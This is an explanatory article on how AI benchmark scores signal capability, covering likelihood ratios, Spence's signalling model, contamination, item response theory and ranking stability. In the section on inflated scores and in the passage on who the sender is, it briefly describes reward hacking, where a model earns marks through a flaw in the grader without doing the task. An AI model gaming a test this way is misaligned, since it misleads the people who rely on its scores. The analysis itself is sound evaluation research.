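# Benchmark scores as signals: when tests separate capable AI systems from less capable ones

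## What a test score reveals, and when it reveals nothing

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, which people use to compare AI systems by score. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a system's score is the percentage it gets right. Other benchmarks set programming tasks and run automatic checks on the resulting code. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a physical mark used as a reference point for measuring elevation. Computer buyers later used benchmarks to choose between machines, and in the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA funded a standard evaluation of speech-to-text systems, which let researchers measure small improvements.

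In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) treat a benchmark as a combination of datasets and a metric that a research community has adopted as its shared way of comparing methods. The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the evaluator is the one that sets, runs or interprets the test, though one company is often both.

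Scores matter because nobody can inspect ability directly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a system's score as a public signal of its latent (unobserved) quality, distorted by noise and any systematic bias. Adding more questions reduces some of the noise but not the bias, such as marks that a system earns because the questions were in its training data.

### Who reads the scores

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) lists four settings in which people use evaluations. Engineers use scores during development to find errors, and buyers use them to choose a model for a job. Operators and regulators want to know whether a system is ready for production and how likely it is to make serious mistakes. Researchers want to know what a model can do in general. Journalists covering AI progress use the same leaderboards. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) add funders. In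 their model, funders direct capital towards high scorers, which makes high scores more valuable to other developers. They assumed this in order to build a simulation and did not measure what funders do. They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to follow standard procedures when testing general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, the US standards agency NIST expects evaluation reports to inform procurement and counts business decision-makers among their readers.

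Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, including policy analysts, researchers and product staff. The interviewees were comfortable using benchmarks to say that one model was better than another. Academics generally thought such comparisons were enough to show research progress, but people in product and policy often did not think they were enough to settle a decision. In their work, a low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one.

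*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam about how the city chooses language models. Many of them found raw scores uninterpretable because they could not connect a number on a leaderboard with their own use case. Yet they also said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the model at the top.

### What a pass is worth

To interpret a pass on a pass-or-fail test, a reader needs to know how often capable systems pass and how often less capable ones do. The likelihood ratio combines these rates by dividing the chance that a capable system gets a given result by the chance that a less capable one does. Doctors use the same ratio for diagnostic tests. According to the clinical guide *Likelihood ratios*, it is the probability of a result in a patient with the disorder divided by the probability of that result in a person without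 it, and it does not depend on how common the disorder is.

The ratio enters a reader's beliefs through Bayes' rule, which *Diagnostic tests performance indices* writes in terms of odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds express what the reader believed before seeing the result, and posterior odds what the reader should believe afterwards.

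Suppose a reader thinks a new system is as likely to be capable as not, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Capable systems pass the test 90% of the time and less capable ones 10%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 90/10, or 9. After a pass, the odds are 9 to 1, which is a 90% probability that the system is capable.

Now suppose developers of less capable systems find a way to imitate the behaviour that the test rewards, and those systems pass 80% of the time. Capable systems still pass 90% of the time, so the ratio of their pass rates is now 90/80, or 1.125, and a pass raises the reader's estimate of the probability that a system is capable from 50% to only 53%. But the overall pass rate, across an even mix of systems, has risen from 50% to 85%, and anyone watching only that rate would take the rise for progress.

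Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, found the same pattern in an experiment on auditing documents. They built documents from claims whose truth they already knew, put two false or unsupported claims in each bad document, and checked five random claims per document. As the documents grew from 10 claims to 80, the overall pass rate rose from 61% to 94%, while the probability that a passing document was sound fell from 82% to 53%. Nobody was faking anything; padding alone made the checks less likely to include an error.

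If capable systems pass a test 90% of the time and less capable ones pass 80% of the time, a failure is more informative than a pass. The failure rates are 10% and 20%, so the likelihood ratio of a failure is one half. A failure therefore lowers the probability that a system is capable from 50% to 33%, a change of seventeen points, while a pass raises it by three. This fits the lopsided practice that Hardy and colleagues heard about, though their interviewees may well have had other reasons for it.

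Each additional weak test adds little evidence. The likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply, so it would take 19 passes at a ratio of 1.125 to match one pass at a ratio of 9. This calculation assumes the tests are independent, and tests open to the same kind of imitation are not.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. These evaluations usually report how often an attack succeeds. But an attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe. If it works on 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack is strong evidence of safety. Kaur adds that relabelling or aggregating the results later cannot yield more evidence than the procedure was able to collect. Likewise, converting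 benchmark scores into ranks or an index cannot reveal a difference that the test did not detect.

### Four ways the ratio falls towards one

A test can be too easy or too hard, systems can fake their passes, and the marking can be wrong. The figures below are illustrative and all assume even prior odds.

| Test | Capable systems pass | Less capable systems pass | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of ability after a failure |
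|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Too easy | 99% | 97% | 51% | 25% |
| Too hard | 2% | 1% | 67% | 50% |
| Passes can be faked | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Three marks in ten are wrong | 66% | 34% | 66% | 34% |

Nearly every system passes an easy test, so a pass is almost no evidence that a system is more capable than the others. Evaluators call a test saturated when the leading systems score so close to the top that readers can no longer tell them apart. A failure would still be informative, but failures are rare. Almost every system fails a hard test, so only the rare pass helps distinguish them. Multiple-choice questions make hard tests even less informative, because guessing gives every system about a quarter of the marks on four-option questions that none of them can answer.

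The last row shows the test that works well, but with three in ten verdicts reversed at random. If five in ten were reversed, both groups would pass half the time and the test could not separate them. Real marking errors rarely fall equally in both directions. Automatic checks on program code, for instance, can accept a repair that breaks a requirement nobody wrote a check for. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a study of how to judge machine-written bug fixes, warns against treating this fault and leaked answers as the same problem. A task with strict checks can have its solution in the training data, and a task that no system has seen before can have weak checks, so new questions fix only the problem of leaked answers.

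### Spence's signalling model

Likelihood ratios measure how strongly a score indicates capability, given how often more and less capable systems earn it. They do not explain why less capable systems pass one test 10% of the time and another 80% of the time. A model of job applicants is the most useful tool for explaining that difference.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity before hiring them. In his example, one group of workers has a productivity of 1 and the other a productivity of 2, and the employer would like to pay each group accordingly. An amount of education *y* costs a less productive worker *y*, in money and effort combined, and a more productive worker only *y*/2. Education does not affect productivity. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required level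 of education, set between 1 and 2, and pays 1 to everyone else, the more productive workers will acquire that level and the others will not. Each round of hiring then confirms the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive.

A benchmark score can signal ability as a diploma does. Suppose a reputation for ability is worth 60 units of resources to the sender, and each score point takes 1 unit from a capable sender and 3 from a less capable one. Readers treat a sender as capable if its score reaches a required level. If that level is 40, the capable sender uses 40 units to gain 60, while the less capable sender would need 120 and so stays at zero. If the level is 10, the less capable sender needs only 30 units, so both reach it. If the level is 70, neither does. The less capable sender breaks even at a score of 60/3 = 20 and the capable one at 60/1 = 60, so any required score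 between 20 and 60 separates the two.

In what economists call a separating equilibrium, different types of sender choose different signals, readers correctly infer each sender's type, and nobody gains by changing course. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so readers keep the beliefs they started with. The likelihood ratio compares how likely more and less capable senders are to reach the required score. It is infinite under perfect separation, because less capable senders never reach that score, and one under complete pooling.

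If the cost per point falls to 0.4 for the capable sender and 0.5 for the less capable one, the dividing lines move to 60/0.4 = 150 and 60/0.5 = 120. If the test has a maximum of 100, every required score that could separate the two is above that maximum. Full marks cost the less capable sender 50 and bring 60, so as long as readers take full marks as proof of ability, both senders get full marks.

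Readers will presumably notice. If they come to give any system at the required score even odds of being capable, reaching that score is worth 30 instead of 60. A requirement of up to 60 points can still persist, because reaching 60 points costs the less capable sender 30, and a sender who falls short looks incapable. Both kinds of sender then bear the cost of reaching the required score, and readers can't use it to tell them apart. Spence noted that stable entrance requirements for jobs can likewise convey no information.

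A score can also partly separate the two types. Suppose all capable senders and one in five of the less capable go for full marks. The likelihood ratio of full marks is then 5, which raises the probability that a sender is capable from 50% to 83% and makes the score worth 50, exactly what full marks cost a less capable sender. So when less capable senders can get full marks at a low enough cost, the score can't fully separate the types, but it can still be informative. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), which studies people who signal ability through work that AI can help to produce, calls this partial pooling. In its model, the two types can also deliver identical quality at different costs, one with AI and one without. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) finds that in labour markets, all types of worker pool once AI tools pass a certain threshold.

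### A difference in cost

A test does not separate capable systems from less capable ones just because high scores take a lot of effort. If each point takes both senders 3 units of effort, both will reach any required score up to 20, and neither will go beyond it. Separation requires what economists call the single-crossing condition, which means that raising the score further takes more effort for a less capable system than for a capable one. The capable sender's effort can be small. If each point takes it 0.1 units and takes the less capable sender 3, any required score from 20 up to the maximum of 100 will separate them.

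In biology, the "handicap principle" holds that a display such as a mating ornament is honest only if it is costly to the animal that produces it. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that honest signals can be stable at any cost, including a negative one, where the signal benefits the sender regardless of how others respond. In these models, signals stay honest because of the trade-off a sender would face if it exaggerated, whatever the cost of an honest signal.

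If a test has a maximum score, the level of cost matters too, because full marks must cost the less capable sender more than the reputation is worth. At 3 a point, full marks cost 300, far above the prize of 60. If both original costs are divided by ten, to 0.1 and 0.3, the capable sender keeps its threefold advantage, but full marks now cost the other sender only 30 and the test stops separating them. Doubling the low costs of 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 1 makes separation possible again, at scores from 60 to 75. The range is narrow because the costs are so nearly equal. Spence made a related point about education that comes only in lumps. If workers can acquire one unit or three and nothing in between, no requirement separates them, even though their costs differ as much as before.

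When scores have no upper limit, making a test harder for everyone accomplishes little. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) analyses a modern version of Spence's model with unlimited signals and calculates what fraction of the prize senders use up in separating themselves by ability. In a standard case the fraction is β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived ability and σ measures how quickly the cost advantage grows with actual ability. With the textbook values of β = σ = 1, it is one half. The formula doesn't include the signal's difficulty, because a uniformly harder test only relabels the scores. The result concerns waste and assumes that separation occurs, but it suggests that an evaluator gains more by widening the gap in cost between more and less capable systems than by raising the cost for all of them.

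### Where the analogy is loose

A benchmark differs from a diploma in Spence's example because ability itself produces part of the score. A system that can do arithmetic gets arithmetic questions right whether or not anyone is trying to impress a reader. Spence distinguished signals, which a person can alter at some cost, from indices, such as age, which a person cannot alter. The part of a benchmark score that comes from general ability behaves like an index at the moment of testing, and the part that a developer can add by preparing for the test is a signal. Some preparation also makes the system better at the work, just as some education makes people better at their jobs. Spence allowed for this, but warned that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily and it may stop working as a signal.

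It is also unclear who the sender is. Usually it is the developer, which chooses the training data and the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task) and decides which results to publish. But a model working through a task on its own may find a flaw in the marking that its developer didn't know about, and producing the signal then takes only a few extra steps of computation. When the developer is the sender, a rich company with a mediocre model could face a lower effective cost per point than a poor company with a good model, and the score would then separate companies by wealth. Spence observed that signaling costs can fall with one type of ability and not with another, so the same characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and useless for others. Similarly, a benchmark that separates systems by medical knowledge may not separate them by how useful they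 are to a doctor.

The most awkward difference is that outsiders cannot observe the costs. Leaderboards don't report what each point cost its developer, let alone what it would have cost a developer with a worse model. Readers must therefore use other evidence, such as what happens to scores when the questions change, to infer whether the single-crossing condition holds. Readers of benchmarks also often lack a way to correct their beliefs, whereas Spence's employer can revise its beliefs after hiring a worker and watching them for a while. Dave and colleagues describe AI ability as a credence good, meaning something whose quality buyers cannot directly assess, and a mistaken belief about such a good can last a long time.

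### Inflated scores and Goodhart's law

Three ways of making points cheap come up constantly in the literature:

- Contamination means that test questions or their solutions were in the system's training data.
- Training on the test task means training on material like the test's, without using its actual questions.
- Exploiting the grader, which researchers also call reward hacking, means earning marks through a flaw in the test set-up instead of doing the task.

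Contamination is harder to spot than its definition suggests. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of reward hacking, notes that filters that search training data for exact matches miss paraphrased questions. It distinguishes several ways test information can leak. Training and test data can include samples from a common source, and test items can be near-duplicates of training items. Even without changing the training data, a developer can repeatedly query the same withheld questions and adjust the system to the results.

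Most benchmarks have no rule against training on the test task. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that one model may outscore another because it had more exposure to that kind of task, even if it is no more capable. Whether this makes a comparison misleading depends on how unequal the exposure was. Unlike memorising answers, which doesn't help with other questions, practising a type of task may well make a system better at it.

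Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, underlies all of these. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Spence's model provides one mechanism. With the original costs of 1 and 3 a point, and a reputation for ability worth 60, any required score from 20 to 60 separated the senders. If that reputation becomes worth 400 because investors and customers have started to follow the leaderboard, the separating range moves to between 133 and 400, above the test's maximum of 100. The test stops working because more depends on it, even though the questions, the marking and the cost of each point haven't changed.

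Dave and colleagues simulate another mechanism that can open a gap between scores and what users get, even if no developer cheats. It requires that the benchmark weights abilities differently from the way users do, and that developers learn from experience that investing in the benchmark raises scores faster than investing in users' needs.

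## The case that scores still rank systems by ability

Inflated scores can still rank systems correctly. If preparing for a test adds ten points to every system's score, all of the systems will look better than they are, but the better ones will still be on top. The ranking fails only if weaker systems gain enough more than stronger ones to catch up with them. Defenders of benchmarks can therefore concede most of the complaints about inflated scores and ask only whether the order changes when someone repeats the measurement.

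### New photographs for ImageNet

The best-known attempt to find out whether scores still rank systems by ability comes from image recognition. For most of the 2010s, researchers ranked image classifiers by how many test pictures they labelled correctly in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 is a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Anyone could download the test pictures, and researchers had been adjusting their models to them for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues then built new test sets for both benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

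They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr during a similar period and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students filled the role of the original student labellers. This produced 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, but the ranking hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, or about five years of progress, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. AlexNet, an early neural network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet and stayed in 64th place. The top model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped to third, but the new leader also scored 72.2%, and with 10,000 pictures the margin of error is about one point either way.

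The drops could have come from bad luck in the new sample, from models having adapted to the old pictures, or from the new pictures being harder. Recht and colleagues ruled out luck because the samples were too large for it. To check for adaptation, they compared older models with newer ones. Newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the same pictures, so if tuning had inflated the scores, an extra point on the old test should have been worth less than a point on the new one. They found the opposite:

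ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A one-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 test became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

*ImageNot* (2024) describes a harsher check. Its dataset matches ImageNet in size but was made as different as possible in other ways, using noisy data from web crawls. The main model designs of the ImageNet era, when trained on it from scratch, ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same relative amount.

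In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo sums up the ImageNet evidence by saying a benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass". But Koyejo notes that Recht and colleagues showed only that the ranking of systems held when the pictures changed. Their result doesn't cover a case in which some developers have trained for the test much more than others.

### Why rankings were enough

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), a book published in October, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt investigates why benchmarking led to progress despite its faults. He sets out his answer in an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept test data locked away, because reuse lets accidents of the data influence the models. They instead put test sets on the internet and competed on them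 for years. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

Hardt accepts the critics' charges, including that benchmarks invite gaming and that test performance gives a skewed picture of what models can do. But he thinks the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks was the order of the models, which held up even though the scores did not. A group choosing between two designs needs only that order, because it can adopt the higher-ranked design without knowing how accurate it will be on the next dataset. Model builders often searched for promising designs on CIFAR-10, where experiments needed less compute, and then scaled them up to ImageNet. Researchers later confirmed that the two benchmarks largely agree on the ranking of popular models.

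A test meant only to rank systems can also be built differently. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best approach is to collect one noisy label per item. Someone who wanted accurate scores might prefer several labels per item, to catch mistakes. But mistakes that affect all systems alike shrink the gaps between them without changing their order, as in the earlier example with three in ten marks wrong, and the labels saved can go to more items.

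Hardt does not claim that language-model benchmarks share this stability. In the classic set-up everyone trained on the same data, whereas developers of language models choose their own, so a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". Averaging over many tasks causes another problem. Suppose system A comes first and B second on one task, and they swap places on another, so their average ranks are equal. Then someone adds a weak system C, which comes last on the first task but between B and A on the second. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's 1.5, so B now leads although neither A nor B has changed.

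### Ability, difficulty and the value of a question

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes it possible to say when a ranking will survive inflation. Its purpose is to compare students who sat exams of different difficulty. In a common version, the probability *p* that a system answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability increases.

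When one system's ability is one unit above a question's difficulty and another's is one unit below, the question separates them better if its discrimination parameter, *a*, is higher. If *a* = 1, the systems answer correctly 73% and 27% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a correct answer is 2.7. If *a* = 3, they answer correctly 95% and 5% of the time, and the ratio is about 20.

The information in an answer, meaning how precisely it helps to locate θ, is

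information = a²p(1 − p)

*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a question that a system passes half the time and 0.0196, about a thirteenth as much, for one it passes 98% of the time. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With *a* = 1, a hundred questions that a system passes half the time give a standard error of 0.2. Reaching the same standard error would take nearly 1,300 questions that it passes 98% of the time.

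Under the same formula, score inflation that comes from equal preparation preserves the ranking but makes it harder to detect. Suppose two systems have abilities of 1 and 0 and face questions with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1. They score 73% and 50%. If all developers prepare for the test and this makes every question 3 units easier for both systems, they score 98% and 95%. On a test of 500 questions, the original gap of 23 points is nearly eight times its standard error, while the new gap of 3 points is about two and a half times its standard error.

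Unequal preparation, by contrast, can reverse the ranking. If preparation adds 3 units for the weaker system but only 1.5 for the stronger one, the weaker system scores 95% and the stronger one 92%. Adding questions of the same kind would only make readers more confident in the wrong order.

### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. If a system scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error of that score is

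√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

A lead is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so two equally able systems would finish at least two points apart about four times in ten. With roughly 3,200 questions, the standard error would fall to one point, and a two-point lead would be reasonable evidence of a difference in ability.

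Evaluators can reduce this error by comparing the systems question by question, since both are usually given the same test. If only one of the two systems is right on 8% of the questions, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest, the standard error of the lead falls to about 1.3 points, but a two-point lead is still weak evidence. The error is smaller on large tests. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the standard error of a score of 80% is about 0.3 points. But many coding and agent benchmarks have a few hundred tasks or fewer, and systems in neighbouring places on their leaderboards are often effectively tied.

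### Signal and noise

A score can also change for reasons unrelated to the choice of questions. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked at the last 30 checkpoints (saved versions) from the training of models with a billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points across those checkpoints. A developer who had stopped training slightly earlier would have reported a different score for nearly the same model.

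They define a benchmark's signal and noise as follows:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar amounts of computing

noise = standard deviation / mean, across the last few checkpoints of one model

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. If a group of models scores between 30% and 42% with a mean of 36%, the signal is the 12-point range divided by the mean, or 0.33. If a model's late checkpoints also average 36%, with a standard deviation of one point, the noise is 1/36, or 0.028, and the ratio is 12.

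Heineman and colleagues tested whether this signal-to-noise ratio predicts anything useful. On each benchmark, they ranked small models trained on 25 different collections of text, then checked how often a pair of billion-parameter models trained on the same collections came out in the same order. They call this share the decision accuracy, because developers use small models to decide what to train large ones on. Signal alone and noise alone predicted decision accuracy poorly, but their ratio explained about 63% of its variation across benchmarks.

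The ratio varied widely between benchmarks. For billion-parameter models it was 27.9 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, 9.8 on MMLU and 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Using 150-million-parameter models to predict the order of billion-parameter ones gave a decision accuracy of 89% on MMLU but 46% on GSM8K, about the same as chance, because GSM8K was too hard for the smaller models.

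Some of the remedies take little work. Heineman and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio on GSM8K from 1.2 to 7.0 and its decision accuracy from 46% to 77%. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. They also found that a larger test is not always better, though the formula for sampling error might suggest it is. Using only 16 MMLU subjects with high ratios improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the whole test. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

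These findings show that a well-chosen benchmark can order models consistently. But the signal includes any spread in scores, whatever caused it. If half the models had seen the answers in training, the spread would grow and the signal-to-noise ratio would improve. Heineman and colleagues' experiment avoided most of this risk because the small models came from a controlled set and no developer's reputation depended on the result.

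### How far different benchmarks agree

If rankings reflect ability, benchmarks with different content should rank models similarly. To test this, researchers put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and apply principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If it explains 90% of the variation, a single number for each model is enough to reconstruct most of the table.

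*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) analyzed about 100 publicly available models and found that a small number of underlying capabilities accounted for their performance. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned training computation into those capabilities. Scores on simple benchmarks could predict precisely how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents on tasks with several steps.

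*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares this pattern with the "general intelligence" factor in human testing, which typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90%. Krakauer cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found 66%. When he split his own models by release date, the first component on four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group had just four models, so the fall may be due to chance. It would also be consistent with developers having begun to specialise.

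Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure from a broader set of benchmarks. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, restricted its analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and found that the first component explained about half of the variation. Its second component favoured models that were good at computer-based agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which explains the title. *ADELE technical blog* notes another disagreement: one research group found a single general factor, while another found three, covering reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. "One or a few" is about as precise as this evidence allows. (Factor models also help researchers judge whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests, which agreement between benchmarks cannot settle.)

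Different benchmarks also tend to rank systems in a similar order. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch warns that differences in release date inflate these correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank the first below the second. Another includes only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks are more likely to disagree about those. Buyers usually choose between models of about the same age, so the headline correlation overstates how much the ranking will help them.

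### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this agreement to place models on one scale even if they took different tests. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to the index's *Overview*. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second must be harder. Epoch can then compare a model that took only the second benchmark with models that took only the first.

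The calculation, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope (the counterpart of *a*) for each benchmark. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and publishes a 90% interval around the other models' values. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because benchmarks separate models poorly near the ends of their range.

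Two of its benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Leaving aside the number of questions and the noise in each benchmark, ARC-AGI is about seven times as informative for a model at 145.4, by the information formula. A model 20 points higher scores close to the ceiling on ARC-AGI, so WeirdML is more informative for it. An index that uses both can keep ranking models after its steeper benchmarks have saturated.

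The index is more reliable for the order of models than for the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The size of the steps depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. This doesn't matter for ranking models, but it does for measuring the speed of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the scale to make forecasts and detect accelerations.

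Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and tries to limit this by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It also says the index may overrate models from developers who optimise more for benchmarks, and sees some evidence of this among models with public weights. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the rankings, funded the paper and contributed researchers to it, though Epoch has full rights over the index.

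### Rankings after equal training

If unequal preparation distorts the order, one remedy is to prepare all the models equally. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. They scored the models as released. Then, for each benchmark, they trained every model on the same task data and scored it again. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, call this procedure tune-before-test and propose it as a way to change developers' incentives.

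Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For models as released, the average τ was 0.52, which, if there are no ties, means that two benchmarks agreed on 76% of model pairs on average. After equal training, the average τ rose to 0.76, or 88% agreement, and τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

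| Measure in Zhang and colleagues | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open (factual questions) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variation explained by the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Variation explained by the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

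Zhang and colleagues have evidence that the extra training revealed this agreement rather than created it. Before any extra training, they measured how well each model predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. This measure predicted the benchmark rankings after extra training with a τ of 0.78 among base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but only 0.51 among instruction-trained models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* found that a different method of equalising preparation, which needs no training data, also brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks into agreement.

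These results support the idea of a common ability more than they support existing leaderboards. Leaderboards mostly rank models as released, and even the two mathematics benchmarks ranked more than a fifth of the pairs in opposite orders when the models were tested that way. Scores after equal training show which model would be best once adapted, so a customer who plans to use a model unchanged may reasonably care more about the original score. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, partly because large models are expensive to train. Some commercial providers also make it hard for outsiders to train their models.

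### Do benchmarks agree because developers train for all of them?

Agreement between benchmarks might come from developers' efforts rather than from a general ability. Epoch's "Claudiness" analysis describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but customers want all of them, so developers improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Krakauer makes a related point about the comparison with human intelligence, noting that developers optimise for known benchmarks, whereas nobody builds the people who take psychologists' tests with those tests in mind.

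When Zhang and colleagues gave all models the same preparation, the common factor grew from 70% to 86% of the variation. It should have shrunk if models did well across the board mainly because their developers had prepared more thoroughly for every test, so the result counts against that version of the objection. But a short round of training on one benchmark's data cannot cancel out months of broad preparation by the developer. Models trained with more computation also scored higher on the common factor. More computation can produce a better model, but it costs more money, so a ranking by ability will partly resemble a ranking by budget.

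Rankings would also keep some value in the contingent world. A model trained separately for twenty kinds of work can do all twenty, provided that the training taught it the work and not just the test. But readers would lose the basis for expecting it to be better at a twenty-first. Epoch treats the Claudiness component as a bit of evidence for this world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data potentially stronger evidence, though that training might also improve performance on other tasks.

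Epoch suggests testing the idea with an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill, to see whether the scores follow the general factor. Choosing the skill is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make well-known tests of unusual skills a biased sample.

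## The case that high scores have become too cheap to produce

The case for pooling is that less capable systems can now match the scores of capable ones, because the easiest way to get a high score may have little to do with being good at the task. Something similar has already happened to the cover letter as a signal.

### Cover letters on a freelancing platform

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, such as building a website, and workers apply with a price and a brief letter. Writing a letter for a specific job used to take a minute or two of reading and typing. In April 2023 the platform added a button that writes a tailored letter from the job description and the worker's profile. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans got the button, and employers cannot see who used it.

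In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. To measure tailoring, they had a language model score about 1.6 million of the cover letters on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job. The five questions about the specific job counted double, and a letter scored zero on them if the worker had pasted nearly the same text into another application. They also used click data to measure how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post.

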